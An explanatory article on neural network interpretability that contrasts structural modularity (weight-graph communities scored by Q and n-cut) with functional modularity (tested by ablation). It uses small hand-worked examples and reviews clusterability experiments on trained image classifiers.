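# Structural and functional modularity in neural networks: why clusters of connected neurons do not by themselves explain a network

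## Two meanings of "module" in a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and a constant (its bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network does its task well. Nobody decides what any particular neuron will do, and interpretability research tries to work out what each one does after training.

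Modularity is one of the ideas researchers have used to try to explain neural networks. If a complicated system consists of simpler parts, an investigator who finds those parts can study them one at a time. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (Sun and Guyon, 2023) points out that the word has no single accepted definition, and it lists limited interaction between modules and functional specialization as separate properties.

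Two meanings of "module" matter most for neural networks. Structural modularity, also called topological modularity, is the degree to which a network's connections divide it into groups, called communities or clusters, that are densely linked inside and sparsely linked to one another. In functional modularity, a module is a part that performs an identifiable task with some independence from the rest of the network. *Functional Modularity in Mind and Machine* makes much the same distinction between structural modularity, which explicit connections produce, and functional modularity, which shows only in how neurons behave.

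### Finding communities in the weights

To look for communities, researchers first turn the network into a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) does this for image classifiers by treating each neuron as a node. An edge joins two neurons in adjacent layers if a weight connects them, and its strength is the absolute value of that weight. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, each node is instead a whole channel (the output of one filter), and the strength of an edge is the sum of the absolute values of the weights linking two channels. The edges have no direction, although signals in the network travel one way. Amer and Maul (2019), in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks*, say that most researchers use undirected edges for simplicity and tractability.

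The graph omits the sign of each weight, so a weight of −4, through which one neuron suppresses another, looks the same as an excitatory weight of +4. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges this about its own version of the graph. The graph also omits the biases, the nonlinear function and the data. Without the data, a weight from a corner pixel that is black in every image counts as much as a weight from the middle of the picture.

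A network of six neurons can show how the scoring works. It has two inputs (x₁, x₂), two hidden neurons (h₁, h₂) and two outputs (y₁, y₂), and each neuron connects to both neurons of the next layer. The four weights within the columns x₁–h₁–y₁ and x₂–h₂–y₂ have absolute value 4, and the four between columns have absolute value 1. The absolute values add up to 20, of which 16 comes from weights within the columns.

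The usual score for such a division is Q. It comes from Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, who were interested in networks of all kinds, a karate club's friendships among them:

Q = Σᵢ (eᵢᵢ − aᵢ²)

Here eᵢᵢ is the share of all edges that lie inside community i, and aᵢ is the share of all edge ends that attach to it. If edges were placed without regard to communities, the expected share inside community i would be aᵢ², so Q is the share of edges inside communities minus the share expected by chance. *A New Metric for Quality of Network Community Structure* (2015) gives the same formula for weighted networks, with sums of weights in place of edge counts. Each column of the six-neuron network holds 8/20 = 0.4 of the weight and half of the edge ends, so Q = 2 × (0.4 − 0.25) = 0.30.

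Amer and Maul give Q in a second form, which makes the comparison with chance visible pair by pair:

Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m) δ(gᵢ, gⱼ)

Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the edge between neurons i and j, kᵢ is the total strength of the edges attached to neuron i, m is the total edge strength in the network, and δ is 1 when the two neurons are in the same community and 0 otherwise. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is the edge strength expected under a null model, a randomized baseline in which every neuron keeps its total strength but connects at random. Since x₁ has a total strength of 5 and h₁ has 10, the expected strength of the edge between them is 5 × 10/40 = 1.25, and the actual strength is 4.

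Filan and colleagues used a different score, the normalized cut or n-cut:

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest)/vol(Xᵢ)

W is the weight that leaves cluster Xᵢ, and vol is the total weight attached to its neurons. A low n-cut means the clusters are well separated. In the six-neuron network, each column has a volume of 20 and a weight of 4 leaving it, so the n-cut is 4/20 + 4/20 = 0.40. Other groupings of the same six neurons have these n-cuts:

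| Grouping | Share of weight inside groups | Share expected by chance | Q | n-cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two columns | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Three layers | 0 | 0.375 | −0.375 | 3 |
| All six neurons together | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row shows that putting all the neurons in one cluster gives a perfect n-cut score, so n-cut is meaningful only when the researcher fixes the number of clusters (Filan and colleagues chose twelve). For two clusters of equal volume, n-cut equals 1 − 2Q.

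Q also needs careful interpretation. Newman and Girvan report that networks with strong communities typically score between about 0.3 and 0.7, and people often quote such figures as thresholds. But the maximum Q depends on the number of groups. With two equal groups it is 0.5, so a score of 0.30 is 60% of the maximum. *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) reports that the highest achievable Q also tends to rise with the size of the network, and that chance fluctuations can give a random graph a very high Q. Q's baseline also fits a layered network rather badly, because it includes some expected connection between x₁ and y₁, which are two layers apart and cannot be connected. Filan and colleagues, who scored their networks with n-cut, worried that any unevenness among the weights can produce clusters by itself. To check, they shuffled the weights within each layer, clustered the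 shuffled network, and tested whether the trained network had a lower n-cut.

None of this repairs the omissions in the graph itself. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and h₂ is a ReLU neuron with a bias of −6, its total input, including the bias, is at most 4 + 1 − 6 = −1, so it never activates. Q is still 0.30, even though the second "community" contains a dead neuron. If h₁ is also a ReLU neuron, multiplying its incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's outputs the same for every input, yet Q for the two columns drops from 0.30 to about 0.16. Q therefore depends partly on how the weights happen to express a function.

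### Functional modules

The functional sense of "module" owes much to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) described parts of the mind as specialized and largely sealed off from one another. Fodor's modules were also localized, as *The Generalist Brain Module* (2025) notes in a review of the debate. His full list had nine features, including speed and a fixed neural architecture, and he did not insist on all of them. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, took four properties from this tradition as a guide to what an experiment should measure. Imagine a network that looks at a photograph of a front door and reports the house number and the colour of the paint. Its digit reader would be a functional module to the extent that:

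- it carries out only a sub-function of the overall task, here reading the number;
- it is domain-specific, meaning that it responds to digits and ignores paint;
- it is separately modifiable, so that damage to it leaves the colour reports intact;
- it has restricted access to information outside itself, which Fodor called encapsulation.

All four come in degrees, and a group of neurons can have some without the others. For example, a group might only read digits but constantly take input from the colour neurons. It would be specialized, because it serves only one task, but its interface (the information that passes between it and the rest of the network) would be wide.

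A functional module can be a set of weights rather than a group of neurons. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, define one as a subset of weights responsible for a chosen target function. They chose weights because a neuron can simply pass signals along, so two computations may go through the same neuron but use different weights.

*Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) quotes the engineer Hod Lipson: "In order to measure modularity, one must have a quantitative definition of function". Lipson proposed measuring how strongly a system's function depends on a given part, and how much that dependence varies with what happens in other parts. He suggested that derivatives could express both quantities, and the paper bases one of its measures of similarity between neurons on that suggestion. If L is the network's error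 and h₁ and h₂ are the activities of two neurons, ∂L/∂h₁ is the effect of the first neuron on the error, and ∂²L/∂h₁∂h₂ is how much that effect changes with the activity of the second. Where the second derivative is zero, the effect of one neuron does not depend, at least locally, on the other.

Independence is hard to measure on a real task. In an earlier paper on their network of two linked parts, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) explain why one cannot simply cut out a part and test whether it does its job alone. The part was never trained on the subtask by itself and has always received outside input, so it will probably fail without some retraining, and retraining changes what is being studied.

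"Functional modularity" sometimes means something weaker. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) uses the phrase for a Q score calculated from correlations between the neurons' activities, following brain-imaging research. Correlated activity is a useful clue to function, but it can mislead. If the houses with high numbers in the training photographs mostly had blue doors, the digit neurons and the colour neurons would be active together even if neither group depended on the other.

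### Removing parts to see what fails

The standard test for functional modularity is ablation, in which an experimenter removes or silences part of a network, often by setting its neurons' activity to zero, and sees which abilities suffer. Neuroscientists have long used brain injuries in a similar way to infer what parts of the brain do. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) still relies on ablation to distinguish functional modularity from a statistical artifact.

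Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) run the test in two ways in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. They switch off one cluster to see whether it is necessary for a task, and they switch off all the other clusters to see whether it is sufficient.

A single ablation may not show whether a group of neurons is specialised for a task or the task is just easily disrupted. Suppose that silencing group A of the front-door network cuts its accuracy on house numbers from 95 to 40 per cent and leaves its accuracy on colours unchanged. Group A may be specialised for reading digits, but reading digits may also just be the harder task, the one that almost any damage would affect first. A double dissociation addresses this by requiring a second group, B, whose removal harms accuracy on colours but not on numbers. A difference in difficulty cannot easily produce both results. Csordás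 and colleagues apply a test of the same form to weights. They find the weights that a network needs for one task and check that these alone support that task and not another. They then remove those weights and check whether the network fails the first task but can still do the other. The removal step works only if the two tasks use entirely separate weights.

Even a double dissociation is not proof. Ablation is easy to interpret in the ideal modular network that Hod and colleagues describe, where the overall task needs every subtask, a single group of neurons carries out each subtask, and no group carries out more than one. But if a network had two copies of the digit reader and either was enough, removing one would do no harm, so the experiment would miss both. Silencing a group also feeds zeros to the neurons downstream, which may fail only because they never received that value in training.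 Béna and Goodman (2025) cite neuroscience work showing that single-lesion experiments, including double dissociations, can mislead about causes.

### Why interpreters hoped that communities would help

Communities are appealing partly because they reduce the number of interactions an interpreter has to study. A network of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs of neurons that might interact. If it splits into ten self-contained groups of 100, an interpreter has 49,500 pairs to consider inside the groups, and 45 pairs of groups. Filan and colleagues give as a reason to want modular systems that people can inspect the function of each module and then combine what they have learned. An interpreter can also cluster the weights without any data and without running the network. If the resulting clusters were functional modules, an interpreter could learn a network's organization from its weights alone.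 But according to Golechha and colleagues, studying modules in isolation is feasible only if the interaction between them is minimal.

The hope rests on two inferences. The first is that a community, a group of neurons with dense connections inside and sparse connections outside, is also a functional module, which does an identifiable job with some independence. This is plausible but far from guaranteed, because a single outside connection can carry the one piece of information that matters, and a dense group can do several jobs at once.

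The other inference goes from functional module to explanation: that finding the part that does a job shows how the network does it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: decomposing the network, describing what the components do and how they interact, and validating the descriptions. Finding communities provides at best a candidate for the decomposition. In one of the paper's examples, a small network learned to add numbers that wrap round, like hours on a clock. A person might do this by carrying digits, but the network used a method based on the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. An ablation could have located the neurons that did the adding without revealing the method they used.

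Sorting neurons into groups also assumes that neurons are the right units to sort, and they may not be. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the presence of a wheel. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) develops the idea. Two neurons can represent three features if each feature is a direction in the plane of their joint activity and the directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along either of the other directions gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. When two are active together, they interfere, and each reads as 0.5. Superposition therefore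 suits sparse features, which are rarely active at the same time, a condition that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also stresses. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains that many neurons leave room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles, and features along such directions interfere only slightly. Dividing a network into communities puts each neuron in exactly one group, so it cannot separate two functions that use different directions across the same neurons.

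Interpreters usually want to find a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given behaviour. Olah and colleagues introduced the term for a set of features and the weighted edges between them, such as wheel and window detectors that feed into a car detector. Their features are directions, so the nodes of a circuit need not be single neurons. Neurons with several meanings make circuits hard to trace. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the one weight between them represents 25 possible connections. Unlike the search for a community, the search for a circuit starts from a behaviour and follows the computation behind it. Two circuits may share components, and a circuit may run through several communities. If most circuits stayed inside one community, tracing them would be much easier, because it could stop at the community's edge.

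## Small networks in which clusters and functions come apart

A community of neurons may not be a functional module, as the two networks below illustrate. Both are small enough to check by hand. Their weights are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic rather than learned through training, so the examples give no evidence about how often such mismatches occur.

### Clusters without any change of function

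The first network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and two outputs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y₁ = h₁ + h₂, y₂ = h₁ − h₂

All eight weights have absolute value 1. Suppose we divide the network into a front group {x₁, x₂, h₁} and a back group {h₂, y₁, y₂}. Four of the eight connections run between the groups. Each input has a total strength of 2 and h₁ has 4, so the front group's volume is 8. The back group's volume is also 8. The n-cut is therefore 4/8 + 4/8 = 1. Q is 0, which means there are no more connections within the groups than expected by chance.

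Now multiply the incoming weights of h₁ by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. Do the reverse for h₂.

| Connections | Position | Strength of each before | Strength of each after |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁–h₁ and x₂–h₁ | inside the front group | 1 | 10 |
| h₂–y₁ and h₂–y₂ | inside the back group | 1 | 10 |
| x₁–h₂ and x₂–h₂ | between the groups | 1 | 0.1 |
| h₁–y₁ and h₁–y₂ | between the groups | 1 | 0.1 |

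The weight between the groups falls from 4 to 0.4. Each input now has a total strength of 10.1 and h₁ has 20.2, so the front group's volume is 40.4. The back group has the same volume. The n-cut drops to 2 × 0.4/40.4, or about 0.02, and Q rises to about 0.49, out of a possible 0.5.

The two networks give the same outputs for every input. For example, with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the original network has h₁ = 4 and h₂ = 2, which give y₁ = 6 and y₂ = 2. The rescaled network has h₁ = 40 and h₂ = 0.2, so y₁ = 0.1 × 40 + 10 × 0.2 = 6 and y₂ = 4 − 2 = 2. For a general factor c, the n-cut is 2/(c² + 1), so even a factor of 3 lowers it to 0.2.

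The groups are also a poor guide to how information flows. Both inputs are in the front group and both outputs are in the back group, so information from the inputs can reach the outputs only through the four weak connections. The connections from h₁ look weak only because its activity is now ten times larger.

ReLU permits this because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, a property called positive homogeneity. A neuron with incoming weights and bias ten times as large has exactly ten times the activity, and outgoing weights a tenth as large cancel the difference. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey such changes across architectures. Leaky ReLU, a variant that lets a little negative signal through, has the same freedom. With tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, the corresponding freedom is only to flip the signs of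 a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together, which makes no difference to a graph built from absolute values. (Close to zero tanh is almost a straight line, so a neuron that stays in that range can still come close to the ReLU trick.)

Attention heads, the parts of a language model that control how much each word draws on the others, allow more ways to change the weights without changing the output. A head compares a "query" vector with a "key" vector, and Zhao and colleagues show that one can multiply the query weights by any invertible matrix and compensate in the key weights. This can mix the coordinates as well as stretch them, so clusters among individual query and key coordinates could result from the choice of axes.

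### Removing the artefact

For ReLU networks, the remedy is to fix the scale of every hidden neuron before measuring anything, and Filan and colleagues give a procedure for this in their appendix A.10. For each hidden neuron, they compute the norm of its incoming weights and bias (the square root of the sum of their squares), scale those weights and the bias to make the norm √2, and adjust the outgoing weights to compensate. In the rescaled network, the incoming weights of h₁ are both 10, so their norm is 10√2. The procedure divides them by 10 and multiplies the outgoing weights by 10, which makes all four weights equal to 1 again. It does the opposite for h₂, and the n-cut returns to 1.

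Filan and colleagues needed normalization because they also trained some networks with a penalty for being hard to cluster. Without it, training could have reduced the penalty just by rescaling neurons, which, they write, would not make the network more modular "in any real sense". They therefore normalized after every training step. They describe this procedure only for these networks. Their general definition of the graph uses the unnormalized weights, with one correction for convolutional networks that use batch normalization, which standardizes each channel's activity. With batch normalization, multiplying a channel's incoming weights by ten has practically no effect on the network, and they cancel this scaling by dividing the weights by the channel's running standard deviation.

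Normalization makes the score independent of arbitrary rescaling, but the score still depends on the chosen norm. The value √2 is a convention, chosen to suit a standard method of setting a network's starting weights. If the norm were 10√2 for both hidden neurons, the same network and groups would have an n-cut of about 1.32.

Another option is to measure something that rescaling cannot change. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), which ranks neurons to decide which ones to prune, notes that multiplying a ReLU neuron's activity by s multiplies its variance by s², so a ranking by variance can be almost arbitrary. If the outgoing weights are divided by s to compensate, the variance multiplied by their squared norm stays the same, because this product reflects the neuron's effect on the next layer. Rescaling had already undermined several measures of how flat the error is around a trained network's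 weights, as *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) notes. That paper argues that such superfluous freedom should ideally not affect the tools researchers use.

### Would training produce such clusters?

Rescaling cannot produce every kind of cluster. In the general rule that *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives, each neuron v has a positive factor λᵥ, which is 1 for inputs and outputs, and the weight from u to v changes by λᵥ/λᵤ. Take two neurons u₁ and u₂ in one layer and two neurons v₁ and v₂ in the next. It follows that rescaling never changes this ratio of absolute weights:

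w(u₁→v₁) · w(u₂→v₂) / [w(u₁→v₂) · w(u₂→v₁)]

If all four weights start equal, the ratio is 1, and no rescaling can make both u₁→v₁ and u₂→v₂ stronger than both cross connections. In the example, the columns x₁–h₁–y₁ and x₂–h₂–y₂ have an n-cut of at least 1 for any choice of scaling factors. So rescaling can split the front of an evenly weighted network from the back, but it cannot create the parallel tracks that an interpreter would most like to match with separate tasks.

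Ordinary training also tends to avoid extreme rescaling. In *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved that under gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps, the squared norm of each ReLU neuron's incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights stays constant. Training usually starts from small weights, so this difference starts small and stays small. For h₁ it is 2 − 2 = 0 in the original network and 200 − 0.02 = 199.98 in the rescaled one, so gradient flow could not reach the rescaled network from small starting weights.

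Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, also discourages the rescaling in the example, which raises that sum from 8 to 400.04. *PathProx* (2022) proves that wherever the penalized error is at a minimum, each ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms.

Neither result completely rules out the artefact. The theorem applies to gradient flow, but real training takes finite steps, and Filan and colleagues used Adam, an algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight. Rescaling by a factor of only 2 would lower the example's n-cut from 1 to 0.4. Comparison with shuffled weights gives some protection, because 14 of the 36 ways to rearrange the rescaled weights within their layers also allow a two-way split with an n-cut below 0.03.

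The example shows that a low n-cut on raw weights is not, by itself, evidence about what a network computes. The clusters in any particular trained network may or may not come from rescaling. An investigator can check by normalizing the weights and clustering again.

### Separate clusters without separate tasks

The second network has real gaps in its wiring. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are never negative, and it has two hidden blocks of two neurons each:

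Block A: a₁ = ReLU(x₁), a₂ = ReLU(a₁)

Block B: b₁ = ReLU(x₂), b₂ = ReLU(b₁)

Block A carries x₁ forward unchanged, and block B does the same for x₂. The network's tasks are to report the sum and the difference of the inputs, and both outputs draw on both blocks:

sum = a₂ + b₂, difference = a₂ − b₂

The graph of the hidden neurons has just two edges, a₁–a₂ and b₁–b₂, each of strength 1. Each block contains half of the edge weight and half of the edge ends, so Q = 2 × (1/2 − 1/4) = 1/2, the maximum. The n-cut is 0. Rescaling cannot be responsible, because a missing connection has weight zero and stays at zero whatever the factors. (If the graph also includes the inputs and outputs, with one output assigned to each block, Q is 0.25.)

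By structural measures the hidden layers could hardly be more modular. But suppose that x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 3, and an experimenter silences one block at a time:

| Condition | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 8 | 2 |
| Block A silenced | 3 | −3 |
| Block B silenced | 5 | 5 |

Silencing block A throws both answers off by x₁, and silencing block B throws both off by x₂. The ablations therefore show no double dissociation, and neither block specializes in the sum or the difference.

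The example shows that communities with no connections between them need not be functional modules for the tasks a network performs, because the output layer can combine them. In this network, it does so for every answer. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks often keep their communities separate and combine them only at the end.

### Functional modularity depends on the list of tasks

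The same ablations look very different if the tasks are "carry x₁" and "carry x₂". The network needs no new weights for this, because half the sum of its two outputs is x₁ and half their difference is x₂:

| Condition | x₁, from (sum + difference)/2 | x₂, from (sum − difference)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 5 | 3 |
| Block A silenced | 0 | 3 |
| Block B silenced | 5 | 0 |

This is a perfect double dissociation. The blocks also fit the ideal that Hod and colleagues describe, with one group per subtask and one subtask per group. But they fail both conditions if the subtasks are instead the sum and the difference.

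Whether a group of neurons is a functional module depends on the list of functions being considered. Once the list is fixed, an experiment can give a definite answer. But two investigators can run the same ablation on the same network and correctly reach opposite conclusions if they use different lists.

We may not be able to identify the right list of tasks from the error the network was trained to reduce. Suppose the network's values for x₁ and x₂ are off by e₁ and e₂. The squared errors in the sum and the difference then add up to (e₁ + e₂)² + (e₁ − e₂)² = 2e₁² + 2e₂², which is twice the total squared error for the tasks "carry x₁" and "carry x₂". Apart from that factor of two, training on either pair of tasks would penalize the same mistakes equally.

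The derivative test that Lipson suggested has the same ambiguity. The second derivative of the squared error with respect to a₂ and b₂ is 2 for the sum alone and −2 for the difference alone, so for each task the effect of one block depends on the other. For the two tasks together, the derivative is 0, so the blocks count as independent.

An interpreter would have good reason to prefer the second list, because "Block A carries x₁, block B carries x₂, and the output layer adds and subtracts them" is a complete explanation of the network and uses the communities. But writing the list after finding the clusters is risky. For any two unlinked blocks, an investigator could define one task as passing on whatever the first block computes and the other as passing on whatever the second computes, which would make the blocks specialized by definition. Hod and colleagues require a subtask to be comprehensible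 and relevant to the overall task, which excludes many contrived lists, but both lists in this example qualify. Csordás and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing the target function first.

Choosing the function first has a drawback familiar from neuroscience. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* observes that studies typically start with a mental operation and look for the related brain region. The field has assigned multiple functions to individual regions this way, but the paper argues that the approach is very limited in what it can reveal about any given region's function.

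Even without a list of named tasks, an investigator has to decide what counts as similar function. Lange and colleagues compared "upstream" measures, based on how inputs affect neurons, with "downstream" measures, based on how neurons affect the outputs or the error. The two kinds of measure can give very different results. If the outputs of the two-block network were x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂, then a₂ and b₂ would have an upstream similarity of 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, because they respond to different inputs. Their downstream similarity would be about 0.95 on the same scale, because they change the outputs in nearly the same direction.

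The disagreement also appears in trained networks. Lange and colleagues trained 249 small networks to recognize handwritten digits, then clustered the neurons in each hidden layer by eight measures of similarity, four upstream and four downstream. None of these measured connection strength directly. Measures of the same type usually produced similar clusters, but the upstream clusters agreed little with the downstream ones. Untrained networks showed the same difference between upstream and downstream clusters, and training reduced it only slightly.

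The two-block example also assumes that an ablation removes whole neurons. Silencing either block spoils both the sum and the difference. But the sum and the difference correspond to separate directions in the joint activity of a₂ and b₂, so removing one direction could spoil the sum and leave the difference intact.

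## Trained image classifiers have more clustered weights than shuffled copies

Testing whether ordinary training produces clusters requires trained networks, not hand-built examples. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) introduced a measure of modularity for fully connected networks, in which every neuron connects to every neuron of the next layer, and applied it to networks trained on small images. In 2021, Filan, Casper, Hod, Wild, Critch and Russell followed it with a study of both fully connected and convolutional image classifiers. Filan's doctoral dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), describes the experiments at length.

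### How spectral clustering finds the groups

The n-cut scores a division of the network, but an investigator has to find a good division first. There are more than 10²⁹ ways to split just 100 neurons into two groups, and finding the split with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, which in practice rules out an exact answer for large networks. Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which solves an easier version of the problem by giving neurons positions on continuous scales before sorting them into groups. It has four steps:

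1. Build the graph. The matrix A holds the absolute weight between each pair of neurons, and the diagonal matrix D holds each neuron's total strength.
2. Compute the normalized Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A). If every neuron holds a number, this matrix gives the difference between each neuron's number and the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers.
3. Find the first k eigenvectors, where k is the number of clusters wanted. An eigenvector is a way of assigning numbers to neurons so that the difference from step 2 is the same multiple of every neuron's own number. That multiple is the eigenvalue. The k eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues give similar numbers to strongly connected neurons.
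4. Use each neuron's k numbers as its coordinates and group the resulting points with k-means. This algorithm places k centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.

The six-neuron network from the first section, with weights of 4 within its two columns and 1 between them, is a convenient test for k = 2. Its first eigenvector gives every neuron the same number and has eigenvalue 0. Its second gives 1 to each neuron in the column x₁–h₁–y₁ and −1 to each neuron in the other column. The neighbours of x₁ then have a weighted average of (4 × 1 + 1 × (−1))/5 = 0.6, which is 0.4 less than x₁'s own number. The same calculation works for the other neurons, so the second eigenvalue is 0.4. The neurons in one column have coordinates (1, 1) and those in the other have (1, −1), so k-means separates the columns. No division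 into two groups can have an n-cut below the sum of the two eigenvalues, 0.4. The columns have an n-cut of exactly 0.4, so the algorithm has found the best division.

In real networks, the coordinates rarely form clearly separated groups. K-means can give different results depending on where its centres start, and it can miss the best division.

### Absolute and relative clusterability

Filan interprets n-cut using a probability. Suppose we pick a cluster at random, then pick one of the connections attached to its neurons, with stronger connections proportionally more likely to be picked. The probability that the connection leads out of the cluster is n-cut/k, where k is the number of clusters. Most of the experiments use twelve clusters, so an n-cut of 9 means that on average 75% of a cluster's connection weight leads out of it.

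Filan and colleagues call a network absolutely clusterable to the extent that its n-cut is low, and relatively clusterable to the extent that its n-cut is lower than those of copies with the weights shuffled within each layer. They made 50 such copies of most networks. In convolutional networks, they shuffled which pairs of channels each slice of a filter connects. A shuffled copy has the same layers, weight values and number of zeros as the original, so only the arrangement of the weights can explain a difference in n-cut. A network with a lower n-cut than all 50 copies has a p-value just under 0.02.

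Absolute n-cuts are hard to compare between architectures. The study's untrained VGG networks, which are deep convolutional networks, had n-cuts of 8.45 to 8.63, lower than the average of 8.88 for fully connected networks that were trained to recognize digits and pruned. Depth probably explains the difference, because an algorithm can divide a deep network into blocks of neighbouring layers while cutting relatively few connections.

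Unlike the null model behind Q, shuffling does not preserve each neuron's total connection strength. If training gives some neurons much stronger connections than others, shuffling evens them out, which might explain part of the difference in n-cut. Researchers can use several baselines to guard against such problems. *Transformer Connectomics* (2026), a study of attention heads, permutes heads within each layer for one baseline. For another, it rewires a graph based on the heads' activity while keeping each head's number of links.

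### Which networks passed

The fully connected networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons each and learned to classify either handwritten digits (MNIST) or small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Filan and colleagues trained each network for 20 epochs (passes through the data), then for another 20 with pruning, which removed weights until 90% were gone. They included pruning because pressure to save connections may be why biological systems are modular.

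They also varied the regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. Some networks had none. Others had dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, or a penalty on the absolute values of the weights (L1) or on their squares (L2, the weight decay of the previous section).

The convolutional networks ranged from small ones with three convolutional layers of 64 channels to a version of VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The team also used two VGGs, three ResNets and an Inception network from a public software package. These six networks came pretrained and classify photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection.

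| Networks | Lower n-cut than untrained networks? | Lower n-cut than shuffled copies? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Yes, except with L1 and pruning | Reliably, if trained without L1 or L2 |
| Small convolutional, same datasets | Yes, except with L2 and pruning | Mixed: L2 helped before pruning, and pruning did not help |
| VGG on CIFAR-10 | Only after pruning, and not with L2 alone | Only with both dropout and pruning |
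| Six ImageNet networks | No comparison | Yes, all six, against 100 copies each |

Dropout had the most consistent effect in the fully connected networks, where it increased both absolute and relative clusterability. Pruning also lowered their n-cuts. L1 and L2 regularization lowered the n-cuts of unpruned networks but made them less clusterable relative to their shuffled copies, likely because these penalties leave many weights close to zero, which makes low n-cuts easier to find even when the weights are shuffled.

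L2 also produced a few n-cuts near zero because small groups of neurons had become effectively disconnected from the rest. A score near zero normally indicates almost perfect separation, but the n-cut counts every cluster equally, whatever its size. If eleven clusters are isolated pairs of neurons and the twelfth is the rest of the network, the score is 0 even though the algorithm has hardly divided anything. Filan and colleagues retrained these networks until the n-cut was well above zero. This was reasonable, but it means the L2 results come from runs selected partly by their outcome.

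A reviewer in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI alignment research, called the results mixed and pointed out that pruning is not common practice. The reviewer also found the result less exciting because pruning seemed so close to clustering by definition. The ImageNet networks partly answer the first point, since they passed the test without being pruned. Pruning also doesn't guarantee clusters, because a sparse graph need not have them. Graphs called expanders, for example, are very sparse but hard to divide, and the shuffled copies of a pruned network are just as sparse as the original.

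Filan and colleagues also tested whether the clustering came only from which connections survived pruning. They shuffled just the non-zero weights, which kept every surviving connection in place but changed its strength. These copies had lower n-cuts than fully shuffled ones, so the pattern of surviving connections contributed to the clustering. The trained networks had lower n-cuts still, so the strengths of those connections contributed too.

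### Significance and separation

A network can beat every one of its shuffled copies and still be poorly separated. In a check on the choice of twelve clusters, Filan and colleagues trained new sets of ten pruned networks and compared each network with 320 shuffles. The results for MNIST with dropout were:

| Clusters (k) | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Weight leaving a cluster, trained | Weight leaving a cluster, shuffled | Networks that beat all 320 shuffles |
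|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 17% | 16% | 0 of 10 |
| 4 | 1.840 | 2.039 | 46% | 51% | 10 of 10 |
| 7 | 4.222 | 4.712 | 60% | 67% | 10 of 10 |
| 10 | 6.688 | 7.421 | 67% | 74% | 10 of 10 |

With ten clusters, there is strong statistical evidence that the trained networks are more clustered. Their n-cuts are about 24 standard deviations below the average for the shuffled copies, whose standard deviation is only about 0.031. But about 67% of the average cluster's connection weight still leaves the cluster, compared with 74% after shuffling. In the six-neuron example, only 20% of each column's weight leaves the column.

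Such a modest difference can be so statistically significant because each pruned network has about 40,000 remaining weights, and randomly rearranging that many gives almost the same n-cut every time. The p-value is therefore a measure of evidence against the weights being randomly arranged. To study one cluster at a time, an interpreter needs to know how much of its input and output is shared with other clusters, and in these networks most of the connection weight goes to other clusters.

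*Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022) calls image classifiers "often highly clusterable", while Golechha and colleagues report that pretrained models form "highly enmeshed clusters". Both can be right, because a network can be much more clustered than chance and still have heavily interconnected clusters.

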